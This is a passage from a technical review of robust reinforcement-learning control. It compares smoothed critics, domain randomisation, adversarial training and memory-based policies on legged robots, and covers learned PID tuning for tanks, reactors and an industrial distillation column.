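| PPO | 6,340 | 4,005 | 37% | 498 | 223 |
| PPO with worst-case search | 5,998 | 3,764 | 37% | 498 | 333 |
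| The same with a smoothed critic | 6,985 | 4,223 | 40% | 498 | 357 |

On Ant, the policy trained with the smoothed critic lost a slightly larger share of its return than the other two, so its lead came from better training rather than greater robustness. On Cartpole, where all three methods start from the same nominal return, most of the improvement came from the search. With a somewhat larger box, smoothing reduced the Cartpole result from 318 to 143. These averages cover only four seeds, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

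Smoothing helped most when the search was too pessimistic. With the largest box on Ant, it raised the nominal return from 181 to 3,076, though ordinary PPO still did twice as well. The improvement fits the idea that false dips in the critic had been harming training.

### The quadruped test

Chen and colleagues then trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to trot and to bound. In simulation they varied friction from 0.4 to 2.5 times its nominal value and the torso's mass by up to 4.5 kilograms either way. They tried four weights for the critic penalty. Each entry below is the lowest average return at a given distance from nominal, where 0 means no change.

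| Penalty weight | Bounding: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Trotting: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.001 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.00005 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 11.2 |

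The paper reports that its method beat PPO in seven of the eight columns. That count takes the best of the four weights in each column, and two of the columns involve no change in conditions. No single weight beat PPO in more than six columns. At the largest changes, smoothing beat PPO in only one of eight comparisons, by 9.09 to 9.04. With a weight of 0.001, the bounding robot had the best nominal return of all and the worst return under the largest changes.

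Smoothing the critics made the policies gentler. The policy's estimated Lipschitz constant fell by 7 to 28 percent, although the penalty applied only to the critic. The largest penalty weight gave the gentlest policy, but across the four weights, gentler policies did not consistently hold up better under the largest changes. Chen and colleagues say that a smoother policy does not imply robustness to changed dynamics.

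The real robot trotted with 2 or 4 extra kilograms at three speeds, under both PPO and the smoothed version with the smallest penalty weight. The smoothed version changed its commands less abruptly in all six cases, which may reduce wear on the motors, but it followed the commanded speed more accurately in only three. With 4 kilograms at 1 metre per second, its average speed error was 0.53 metres per second against PPO's 0.67, but at 0.8 metres per second it was 0.58 against 0.52.

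## Training on varied dynamics, and policies with memory

A designer can also keep the policy's form and change its training conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues' robots recovered from pushes best after training from varied starting poses. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on varied dynamics doubled the score on HalfCheetah but did little on Walker2d. If training conditions account for most differences in robustness, simplicity may matter mainly for policies trained on a single set of dynamics.

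### Two objectives for an uncertain plant

Ordinary training maximises the return under nominal conditions. Robust training maximises the lowest return anywhere in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\Theta \in \mathcal{U}} \eta_\Theta(\pi).$$

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over a distribution of dynamics that the designer chooses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim p_{\text{train}}}[\eta_\Theta(\pi)].$$

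The one-dimensional plant from the earlier examples shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the designer knows only that the actuator strength $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.9, with every value equally likely.

| Objective | Best gain | Cost at $b = 0.5$ | Cost at $b = 1$ (nominal) | Cost at $b = 1.9$ | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Average | 0.93 | 2.17 | 1.08 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
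| Worst case | 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

Each row describes a policy with one parameter, so the differences come entirely from the training objective. The policies trained for robustness perform only 4 to 8 percent worse at nominal strength. If $b$ can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 3, the best worst-case gain is 0.73, which performs 29 percent worse at nominal strength. Stability requires $0.2 < bk < 2.2$, so no fixed gain works if the strongest possible actuator is 11 or more times as strong as the weakest.

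### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the search for the worst dynamics to an opponent:

1. Give a second learning program control of something that can make the policy fail, such as pushes on the body or the plant's parameters, within stated limits.
2. Hold the opponent fixed and train the policy for a while.
3. Hold the policy fixed and train the opponent to lower the return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then discard the opponent and keep the policy.

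The policy and the opponent can get stuck in a cycle. In the example, the opponent responds to a gain of 1.2 with $b = 1.9$. The best gain for that plant is 0.63, and the opponent responds to it with $b = 0.5$. The best gain is then 2.4, and the opponent returns to $b = 1.9$. If the policy changes only slightly in each round, the gain falls when it is above 1.0 and rises when it is below, so it stays close to the worst-case optimum.

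Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, writes such a contest as a formal game. For a plant with one state and one input, the controller tries to minimise, and the opponent to maximise,

$$\sum_t \left(q\,x_t^2 + r\,u_t^2 - \gamma^2 w_t^2\right),$$

where $q$ and $r$ weight the deviation and the control effort. The opponent chooses the disturbances $w_t$ and also the plant's constants, which then stay fixed for the whole run. The last term charges the opponent for large disturbances. Without it, the opponent could win simply by pushing without limit.

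The opponent's limits therefore determine which disturbances the policy learns to handle. If they allow disturbances that never occur in use, the policy loses performance with no benefit. This may partly explain why RARL, which trains against forces on the body, had less than half the average return of ordinary training on HalfCheetah in the *RRLS* comparison.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation needs no opponent:

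1. List the uncertain parameters and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of every run, draw a value for each parameter and set the simulator accordingly.
3. Run the policy without giving it those values.
4. After many runs on different plants, change the policy in the direction that raises the average return.
5. Repeat until the return stops rising, then freeze the policy.

The idea of varying the simulation during training is older than deep learning. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers in 1995 added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning, in what was arguably the first transfer of a learned policy from a simulator to a real robot. Newer methods change the simulator's physical parameters directly.

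In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used a typical modern domain randomisation setup as a baseline for a humanoid robot. They varied friction and the masses of the robot's parts from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal, motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal, and delay from 0 to 10 milliseconds. They also shifted centres of mass by up to 3 centimetres and pushed the robot at random. Training used 4,096 simulated robots at once and took about 983 million steps, or 91 days of motion at 125 actions per second.

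Because the objective is an average, training may produce a policy that falls on a few of the simulated robots but walks faster on the rest. Under the worst-case objective, faster walking on the rest cannot make up for those falls.

Randomising over wide ranges can also reduce performance. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020), a four-legged robot trained to trot reached a top speed of 0.9 metres per second with randomisation and 1.1 without. In *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), wider ranges led to lower returns at the end of training, and the policies kept the robot's body lower, a more cautious posture. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of parameters can train a policy to ignore differences that matter. It recommends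 first measuring the robot as accurately as is practical, then randomising only over the remaining uncertainty.

Xiao and colleagues reduced this drawback by giving the policy two extra inputs. They first trained an ideal policy and a model of the robot's motion in a simulator with fixed dynamics. They then trained a second policy on varied dynamics, and at each step gave it the action that the ideal policy would take and the observation that the model predicted would follow. This more elaborate policy was more accurate and more robust than the one it replaced. Its error in tracking the commanded speed fell from 0.387 to 0.162 on rough slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs, though its turning error on stairs rose slightly. It also survived heavy, unfamiliar payloads more often than the baseline.

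### An actuator of unknown sign

Some changes are beyond any fixed gain. Suppose that someone may have wired a motor backwards, so that the actuator strength in

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + b\,u_t$$

is either $+1$ or $-1$. With $u_t = -k\,x_t$, the first case requires a gain between 0.2 and 2.2, and the second requires one between −2.2 and −0.2. These ranges don't overlap. Every gain that stabilises the plant for one sign makes deviations grow for the other, so neither adversarial training nor domain randomisation can find a good one.

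A policy that remembers one trial action can stabilise both:

1. At the first step, apply a small action $u_0$.
2. Measure the next state and calculate $\hat b = (x_1 - 1.2\,x_0)/u_0$.
3. From then on, apply $u_t = -1.2\,\hat b\,x_t$, which removes the whole deviation in one step.

From a deviation of 1, a trial action of 0.3 gives a next state of 1.5 if $b = +1$ and 0.9 if $b = -1$. The total costs are 3.25 and 1.81, compared with 1.00 for a designer who knew the sign in advance. This extra cost is incurred only once, however long the run.

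When there is noise, a larger trial action reveals the sign more reliably but disturbs the plant a little more. If each step adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1, a trial action of 0.1 gives the wrong sign 16 percent of the time, and one of 0.3 does so about 0.1 percent of the time. Control engineers call this tradeoff the dual control problem, because each action both steers the plant and provides information about it.

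Memory alone isn't enough if the policy remains linear. Any linear controller with memory, including every PID controller, corresponds to a ratio of two polynomials $N(z)/D(z)$, and in the closed loop, deviations can grow or shrink per step by any factor $z$ that solves

$$(z - 1.2)\,D(z) + b\,N(z) = 0.$$

At $z = 1.2$, the left side equals $b\,N(1.2)$, which is zero or negative for at least one of the two signs of $b$. The controller can't use future measurements, so $N$ has no higher degree than $D$, and the left side is positive for very large $z$. For that sign of $b$, the left side must therefore equal zero at some $z \geq 1.2$, which means that some deviation grows by 20 percent or more per step. The policy with the trial action avoids this because it multiplies the remembered $\hat b$ by the present deviation, which no linear rule does.

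Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very similar plant as an open challenge for their own linear controllers. They also show that linear memory is sometimes sufficient. In

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \text{ or } -1.1,$$

no fixed gain stabilises both cases, but the rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ does. Over two steps the plant multiplies a deviation by $a^2 = 1.21$ whatever the sign of $a$, so a correction based on the previous deviation points the right way in both cases.

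More memory also helped when the uncertainty was less artificial. Fujinami and colleagues drew ten inverted pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, and looked for one linear controller to balance them all. The cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the five most recent states. The form of the memory also mattered. On a plant with $a = \pm 2$, a weighted sum of the last five states reached a cost of 5.1, while a more general controller that updates an internal memory reached 21.8. The general controller had a shorter memory in that test, but its training was also less stable, which is a reason to prefer the simpler form when either would work.

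Rantzer gives a rule for unknown signs that goes on learning throughout the run. Applied to the plant above, it is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} -K x_t & \text{if } \sum_{\tau < t} (x_{\tau+1} - 1.2\,x_\tau)\,u_\tau \ge 0, \\ \;\;\,K x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each term in the sum is positive if the plant moved in the direction of the action and negative if it moved the other way. In one of Rantzer's simulations, the actuator's sign changed after ten steps. The controller adapted, but more slowly than at the start, because the data from before the change still favoured the old sign. A long memory reduces the effect of noise but makes a policy slower to respond to drift.

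Both sign-learning rules are short and have few parameters. They are more complex than a fixed gain only in that they store information and use it nonlinearly. A changed plant can therefore require a more complex policy without requiring a large network.

### Uncertainty makes history useful

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that the unknown sign is an instance of something general. If a policy observes the full state and the environment is known, some policy that ignores the past is at least as good as any other. Limited training data, however, leave several environments possible. If $\mathcal{D}$ stands for those data, the expected return in a new environment is

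$$\mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim p(\Theta \mid \mathcal{D})}[\eta_\Theta(\pi)],$$

where $p(\Theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ expresses how plausible each environment remains after training. It is as if someone drew $\Theta$ at the start of each run and hid it. Past observations and actions then carry information about $\Theta$ that the present observation may lack, and the best policy will generally use them. The equation has the same form as domain randomisation, with $p(\Theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ in place of the designer's distribution. It assumes that the true environment really comes from the distribution the designer had in mind before training.

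Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with pictures of clothing. A policy guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and continues with the same picture until it is right. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one answer per picture. On new pictures, it either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer for the rest of the run. Ghosh and colleagues then altered the policy so that after a wrong guess it tried the remaining labels in order of confidence. Since there are ten labels, the altered policy can lose at most nine points per picture. It performed equally well in training and much better on new pictures.

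In another of their examples, a cruder policy does better. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo. It learns to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. If it can read only 80 percent of new maps, looking through the windows is better. Uncertainty about the environment can be a reason to ignore a detailed signal, as the information penalties encourage, or to remember more, depending on whether the policy can find out during the run what has changed.

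### Adaptive locomotion

Legged robots can often find out, because a heavier body or a slippery floor shows up within a few steps in how the robot responds to its own commands. RMA (rapid motor adaptation), a method from 2021, makes use of this in three stages:

1. Train a policy on varied dynamics, and give it a short summary of the true parameters as an extra input. Only a simulator can supply this.
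2. Train a second network to estimate the summary from recent observations and actions.
3. On the real robot, use the estimate in place of the true summary.

A recurrent policy can learn the same thing without separate stages. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation during training than memoryless ones and transferred better to a real robot. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, support this with theory, bounding how much worse a policy trained by domain randomisation can do than the best policy for the real plant. They show that transfer can succeed without any real training data under mild conditions, and they stress the importance of memory.

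In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) tested memory on a far wider range of dynamics. One policy had to control 100 simulated robots with different numbers and arrangements of limbs. They then tested it on 2,400 variants of those robots that differed in properties such as damping, density and range of joint motion, and on 70 robots with new bodies. Adding a recurrent network for each limb raised the average return on unseen robots in all four environments, over ten seeds.

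The policy already received each limb's mass, shape and joint limits as inputs, so the memory must have supplied information missing from these inputs. Engwegen and colleagues also checked whether the extra parameters explained the gain, and found that they did not. Adding a similar number without memory often made training unstable, and the runs that did train well were no better than runs without the extra parameters.

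### A quadruped that did not need randomisation

Varied training isn't always necessary. Xie and colleagues trained a four-legged Laikago robot at a single setting of its physical parameters, using a memoryless two-layer network. In simulation, the trotting policies stayed upright with 9 extra kilograms or a delay of 17 milliseconds. The real robot tolerated 10 extra kilograms or a delay of 16 milliseconds. The pacing gait transferred less well, with the robot carrying 20 extra kilograms in simulation but only 8 in reality. These tolerances were much wider than the likely errors in the simulator, where the mass was correct to within about 5 percent and the real delay was under 4 milliseconds.

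Earlier researchers had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues attributed their success to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the PD controllers at the robot's joints were soft, so the legs yielded on contact. They then reversed each choice and tried to compensate with domain randomisation. The table shows the largest disturbance that the policies survived in simulation, averaged over three policies of each kind, and whether they worked on the real robot.

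| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | success |
| Pacing, no body velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failure |
| The same, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failure |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | success |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failure |
| The same, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failure |

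Randomisation greatly increased tolerance of delay, which the real robot hardly needed. It reduced tolerance of extra mass, although mass was one of the randomised parameters. That drop is uncertain, because the 18 kilograms for stiff joints varied widely between policies. When Xie and colleagues randomised only delay, with the standard design, tolerance of delay rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. They recommend randomising only the parameters that cause trouble.

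Two kinds of simplicity had opposite effects on the robot. Soft joints, which make it react gently, helped, but removing the velocity estimate, which reduces the information the policy can use, made it fall sideways. A memory might have restored some of the lost information, because successive readings contain information about speed, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

Their result depends on an accurate simulator and a lenient test, which counted a robot as successful if it stayed upright for ten seconds, even if it did not follow the commanded speed. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports the opposite result. In an undisturbed simulator, policies trained without randomisation survived about as often as the others, but on the real robot, strong vibrations made them fall at once.

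### Springs that were missing from the simulator

Domain randomisation can vary only the parameters that a simulator has. Cha and colleagues point out that changing a mass or friction coefficient has the same effect on a robot's motion as adding a certain torque at each joint. The simulator's equations limit which torques these changes can produce. If the real joints behave like springs and the simulator has no springs, no choice of mass and friction will reproduce that behaviour.

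They therefore added the torques directly. At the start of each run, they drew random weights for a small neural network, which converted the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres for the rest of the run. These networks were not trained. Each one changed the simulated dynamics in an arbitrary way, and the policy had to walk despite thousands of them. Half of the simulated robots received no extra torque, so that the policy also learned a proper gait.

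They compared this method with domain randomisation and with ERFI, which adds random forces that don't depend on the robot's state. After training, they fitted every joint of the simulated humanoid with a spring, which none of the policies had been trained with, and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second.

| Training | Speed, nominal | Speed, joint damping and friction at training limits | Speed, added springs |
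|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| ERFI | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random disturbance networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The domain-randomised policies were already far too slow without the springs, so the last column only partly reflects the effect of adding them. The policies did better in another test in the same paper, which reports their typical error at this speed under nominal conditions as 0.20 metres per second. That error is incompatible with an average speed of 0.42 metres per second. Even the best method lost more than half its speed with the springs.

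The hardware results are consistent with this. All three methods walked on an ordinary laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the domain-randomised policies fell with every training seed, ERFI succeeded with some seeds, and the disturbance networks succeeded with all of them.

All three methods are described as using the same policy network, with a recurrent memory of 256 units. If so, neither the size of the policy nor its memory can explain the differences. A policy can learn to identify only the kinds of change that occur in training. The domain-randomised policies had never trained on a robot whose joints pulled back towards a fixed position, which is probably why they failed despite their memory.

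### Comparing architectures on one set of dynamics

When $\Theta$ never changes during training, a policy can't learn to use memory to identify changes in it, and extra capacity can only help the policy fit that one plant more closely. Comparing simple and complex policies under these conditions therefore tests the main risk of complexity, which is overfitting, but omits one of its main benefits, which is the ability to adapt to different plants. Zhao and colleagues' finding that 16-unit layers did better than 64-unit layers comes from such a comparison. The finding is relevant to an engineer who has a single simulator and can't say what might change, but it may not hold for policies trained on many plants.

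Training on varied dynamics is at a disadvantage when policies have no memory, because a memoryless policy must find one compromise for every plant, like the single gain in the example. The compromise gets worse as the range of plants widens. This may be why varied dynamics did not help Zhao and colleagues' memoryless networks on Walker2d.

Simplicity could still be useful when the training dynamics vary. Lu and colleagues' information penalty raised returns in unseen settings even though all their policies had trained on varied dynamics. To separate the effect of simplicity from that of varied training, an experimenter would train small, large and recurrent policies on a single plant, a moderate range of plants and a wide range, then test all nine combinations on the same unseen plants. If the small policy's lead over the large one disappeared as the range widened, simplicity would have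 been making up for a lack of variety in training.

Engwegen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment by training policies with and without memory on 25, 50, 75 and 100 robots. Returns on unseen bodies rose with the number of training robots for both, which agrees with the Occam bound, where four times as many environments halve the largest possible gap. The policies with memory did better at every training set size. Their advantage grew with the number of robots, most clearly on sloping ground, so an experiment with only 25 robots would have underestimated the value of memory.

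## Learned controllers in industrial plants

Most industrial plants already run on PID controllers, which are simple but keep a record of past errors. A learned policy for a refinery or a heating network has to improve on them while coping with slow responses, ageing equipment and operators who can't let it experiment freely.

### Slow responses, drift and hard limits

Delays are much longer than on a robot. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, worked on a small laboratory plant in which a pump fills an upper tank and the water drains back into a lower one. Their fitted model is equivalent to

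$$301\,\dot y(t) + y(t) = 3.44\,u(t - 9.2),$$

where $u$ is a change in the inflow, $y$ is the resulting change in the level, and time is in seconds. The level doesn't move for the first 9 seconds, and then takes about five minutes to complete 63 percent of its change. With a purely proportional controller, this model becomes unstable at a gain of about 15. If the delay doubled, the limit would fall to just under 8. Large production units can take hours to respond.

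Plants also change over time. In a reactor, the catalyst loses activity with use, and the feed's composition may change from day to day. In the two-tank system, water leaves the upper tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. If deposits in the pipe reduce the outflow at any given level by 10 percent and the pump keeps running at the same rate, the level rises by 23 percent, from 60 to 74 centimetres. A PID controller would bring the level back to its target, but a memoryless policy, like the short formula for the two simulated tanks, would probably correct only part of the error.

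Sticking valves are difficult even for PID controllers. Such a valve doesn't move until the command has changed by perhaps 2 percent, and then it jumps. While it is stuck, the accumulated error keeps growing, so the valve eventually moves too far, then does the same in the other direction. The plant can cycle around its target indefinitely, even if an engineer has tuned the controller correctly for a smooth valve.

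Hard limits cause a related problem. If the pump is already at full power and the level is still too low, the error continues to accumulate but cannot increase the inflow. Once the level reaches its target, the accumulated error keeps the pump running too hard. Engineers call this windup, and industrial PID controllers include a correction for it.

Operators can't allow much trial and error on a plant that has to deliver a product, so training usually needs a simulator. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues point out in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) that a simulator takes considerable work to build and check, and that manufacturers often don't disclose how their components and built-in controls work. Engineers may have to update the simulator and retrain the policy when equipment ages, or when the owner adds a component or changes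 the electricity tariff.

A learned controller also has to fit into an existing hierarchy. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one, in which an optimisation program chooses the most profitable operating conditions, MPC turns them into targets, and PID controllers move the valves. MPC can include the plant's limits directly in its calculation. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) rates the handling of limits as straightforward for this kind of optimisation and immature for reinforcement learning. However, a trained policy needs almost no computation while it runs.

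Learning can also support existing controllers. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, cite a system that uses reinforcement learning to keep adjusting an MPC model's parameters to follow changes such as catalyst ageing.

### Random search for PID settings

The simplest way to apply learning to a PID controller is to search for its settings. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*, adapted the random search that Mania and colleagues had used for linear robot policies. A small matrix $M$, which starts at zero, converts the plant's latest response into changes to the PID settings:

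$$K = K_0 + M x.$$

Here $K_0$ contains the initial settings, and $x$ lists the plant's output at successive times after the target changes. Each round records $x$, tests $N$ random changes to $M$, each in both directions, and shifts $M$ in the directions that made the output follow a desired curve more closely.

The settings stay fixed during each response. This is a sensible precaution, because switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each would stabilise it alone.

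In a simulated test, the plant's gain, which is how strongly its output responds to the controller, rose by 30 percent over 400 rounds, while its delay varied randomly around one time unit. The search adjusted the settings and kept the error steady throughout. The test did not include a controller left at its initial settings, but its performance can be estimated because those settings came from SIMC, a standard set of tuning formulas. With the formulas' default choice, a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ that goes once around the loop returns scaled by $1/(2\omega)$ and lagging by a quarter of a cycle plus $\omega$ radians. The lag reaches half a cycle at $\omega = \pi/2$, where the scale factor is $1/\pi$. The plant's gain could therefore rise to $\pi$ times its original value before the loop became unstable. A rise of 30 percent would have made the response less smooth but not unstable.

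The search also needs a lot of plant time. Each round uses $2N+1$ responses, where $N$ is the number of random changes per round. With five random changes per round and one hour per response, 400 rounds would take six months. The plant would run on trial settings for most of that time.

### A PID controller as a four-weight policy

In their two-tank experiment, Lawrence and colleagues treated the PID controller itself as the policy. It sets the inflow by adding a correction to the previous value:

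$$u_t = u_{t-1} + k_p\,\Delta e_t + k_i\,\Delta t\,e_t - k_d\,\Delta^2 y_t + k_\tau\,\Delta t\,e^{(u)}_{t-1}.$$

The error $e_t$ is the target level minus the measured one, and $\Delta e_t$ is its change since the previous step. $\Delta^2 y_t$ measures how fast the level's rate of change is changing, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The last term corrects for windup, and $e^{(u)}$ is the difference between the command the controller calculated and the one the pump could carry out. Training adjusts the four weights $k_p$, $k_i$, $k_d$ and $k_\tau$.

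The training method was a version of TD3 with a deep network as its critic. After a batch of data, the program calculated for each recorded moment whether slightly more inflow would have raised the critic's estimate of future reward. If it would have, mainly when the level was too low, the program raised $k_i$. The critic ran only on the training computer, and the plant received four numbers, which ordinary industrial hardware can use.

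Lawrence and colleagues trained on the real tanks, without a simulator or earlier data. Two of their three runs avoided the pump's limits, and performance levelled off within 40 minutes in all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* explains that, to protect the plant, their software could return to PID settings known to be stable if tracking became too poor. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar rule, restoring the original settings during a run once the running score passes a fixed multiple of a benchmark.

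The table compares the learned settings with those from SIMC and from Accutune III, a commercial program that tunes controllers automatically. The first column shows the absolute error summed over time, divided by the size of the change in target.

| Tuning method | Total error | Overshoot | Settling time | Maximum sensitivity $M_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, mean of three runs | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s | 1.32 |
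| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s | 1.25 |
| Accutune III | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s | 1.41 |

The learned settings had the lowest total error, 18 percent below SIMC. They had an advantage on this measure because the training reward penalised absolute error and, to a small extent, changes in the inflow, while the other two methods are designed for different goals. The test also used the same target levels as the training.

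The last column measures robustness by $M_s$, the largest factor by which the feedback loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. The loop's gain can increase by a factor of at least $M_s/(M_s-1)$ before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is at least $2\arcsin(1/(2M_s))$. These minimums are 4.1 and 45 degrees for the learned settings, 5.0 and 47 degrees for SIMC, and 3.4 and 42 degrees for Accutune III. By this measure, SIMC is slightly more robust than the learned settings, although Lawrence and colleagues rate the robustness of reinforcement learning as excellent and that of SIMC as neutral. They also report that the learned settings coped with changes to the real tanks. All three controllers have wide margins, and the differences in $M_s$ are small.

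The experiment is mainly evidence that simple policies train quickly. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the short training time to the small number of weights and to the PID controller's built-in ability to follow targets, which learning only has to improve. They did not train a neural-network policy on the same tanks, so the results don't show whether a policy with four weights copes better with changes in the plant than one with several thousand.

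Training on varied plants can make tuning quicker still. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by McClement and colleagues that trains a program on many simulated plants, each with its own delay and speed of response. The program can then tune a simple controller on a new plant without further training. It works like the adaptive policies for legged robots, except that it outputs controller settings. An engineer still has to supply the rough size of the plant's gain and response time.

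### A PID layer inside a network

A PID controller with fixed settings suits a plant that always operates near the same point. If the plant responds differently at different temperatures or loads, engineers often prepare a table of settings and switch between them. Bloor and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network. At every step, the network reads the three most recent measurements and targets and chooses the settings, and an ordinary PID formula then calculates the change in the action:

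$$\Delta u_t = K_p(s_t)\left[\Delta e_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_i(s_t)}\,e_t + \frac{\tau_d(s_t)}{\Delta t}\,\Delta^2 e_t\right].$$

This method is called control-informed reinforcement learning. Its formula produces a change to the action rather than a new absolute value, so the action doesn't jump when the settings change suddenly.

Bloor and colleagues tested a network that chooses the settings of two PID loops in a simulated reactor. The reactor turns substance A into a product B, some of which then turns into an unwanted substance C. One loop controls the concentration of B through the coolant temperature, and the other controls the liquid volume through the inflow. Training used nine target concentrations between 0.1 and 0.8 moles per cubic metre. They compared this network with one that commanded the coolant and inflow directly and with a static PID controller that they had tuned on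 the same nine targets. The network that chose the settings had three layers of 16 units, or roughly 900 parameters. The direct network needed three layers of 128 units, or about 35,000 parameters, to do comparably well in training.

The table shows the total reward in each test, where values closer to zero are better.

| Test | PID layer in a network | Static PID | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
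| Targets of 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75, the first just outside the training range | −1.33 | −1.77 | −2.08 |
| Targets up to 0.88, well above the training range | −4.04, unstable | −6.81, unstable | not reported |
| The same test, after further training at high concentrations | −2.07 | not retuned | not reported |
| Feed of A rises without warning to 1.75, within the training range | −1.38 | not reported | −1.76 |

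In the first test, the static PID controller, with six constants, did better than the network with 35,000 parameters, and the combination did better than either. Only one of the three targets was outside the training range, and only slightly. Bloor and colleagues call the combination's advantage over the static controller marginal and say it could be due to how they tuned that controller.

The high target is a harder test because the reactor's response changes direction. More heat produces more B up to a peak, but at coolant temperatures above about 390 kelvin the second reaction speeds up and consumes B, so heating past the peak leaves less of it. A controller with a positive gain responds to the shortfall by heating the reactor further, which makes the shortfall worse. This resembles the actuator of unknown sign, which no fixed gain can handle. The network with the PID layer could have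 set a low or negative gain, since its permitted range for the concentration loop ran from −5 to 25, but it had never trained in that region and kept the gain high. Its built-in structure was not enough to stabilise the reactor there, but after training in that region it lowered the gain and did so. The scores of −4.04 and −6.81 are weak evidence of which unstable controller was safer, because both depend on how long the test ran.

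The fourth row shows a result for changed dynamics, though within the training range. Training included feed concentrations of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 moles per cubic metre, while the reactor's normal feed is 1. No policy received the concentration as an input. Bloor and colleagues credit the PID layer with the better result because it reacts to the measured error whatever the cause. However, the PID layer also keeps a record of past errors, because it adds each correction to the previous action. The direct network apparently lacks this memory and calculates each action from recent measurements alone. The comparison didn't include a network that outputs changes in the action, which would have had the same memory, so the benefit could come from the memory, the PID form or having fewer parameters.

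Each entry in the table is a single score, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Training would also take far too long on a real reactor. The settings that Bloor and colleagues list amount to at least four months of reactor time, although the simulation took about ten minutes on a laptop.

### Distillation at ENEOS Materials

The longest-running field use is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic-rubber company, runs the plant, and Yokogawa supplies its control equipment. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the rubber. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while making the most of waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. PID and more advanced controllers had not managed this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement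 learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

The learned controller uses an algorithm called FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Algorithms of this family give each possible action a score and choose high-scoring actions more often. In a kernel method, the score is a weighted sum of similarities,

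$$\Psi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, k\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

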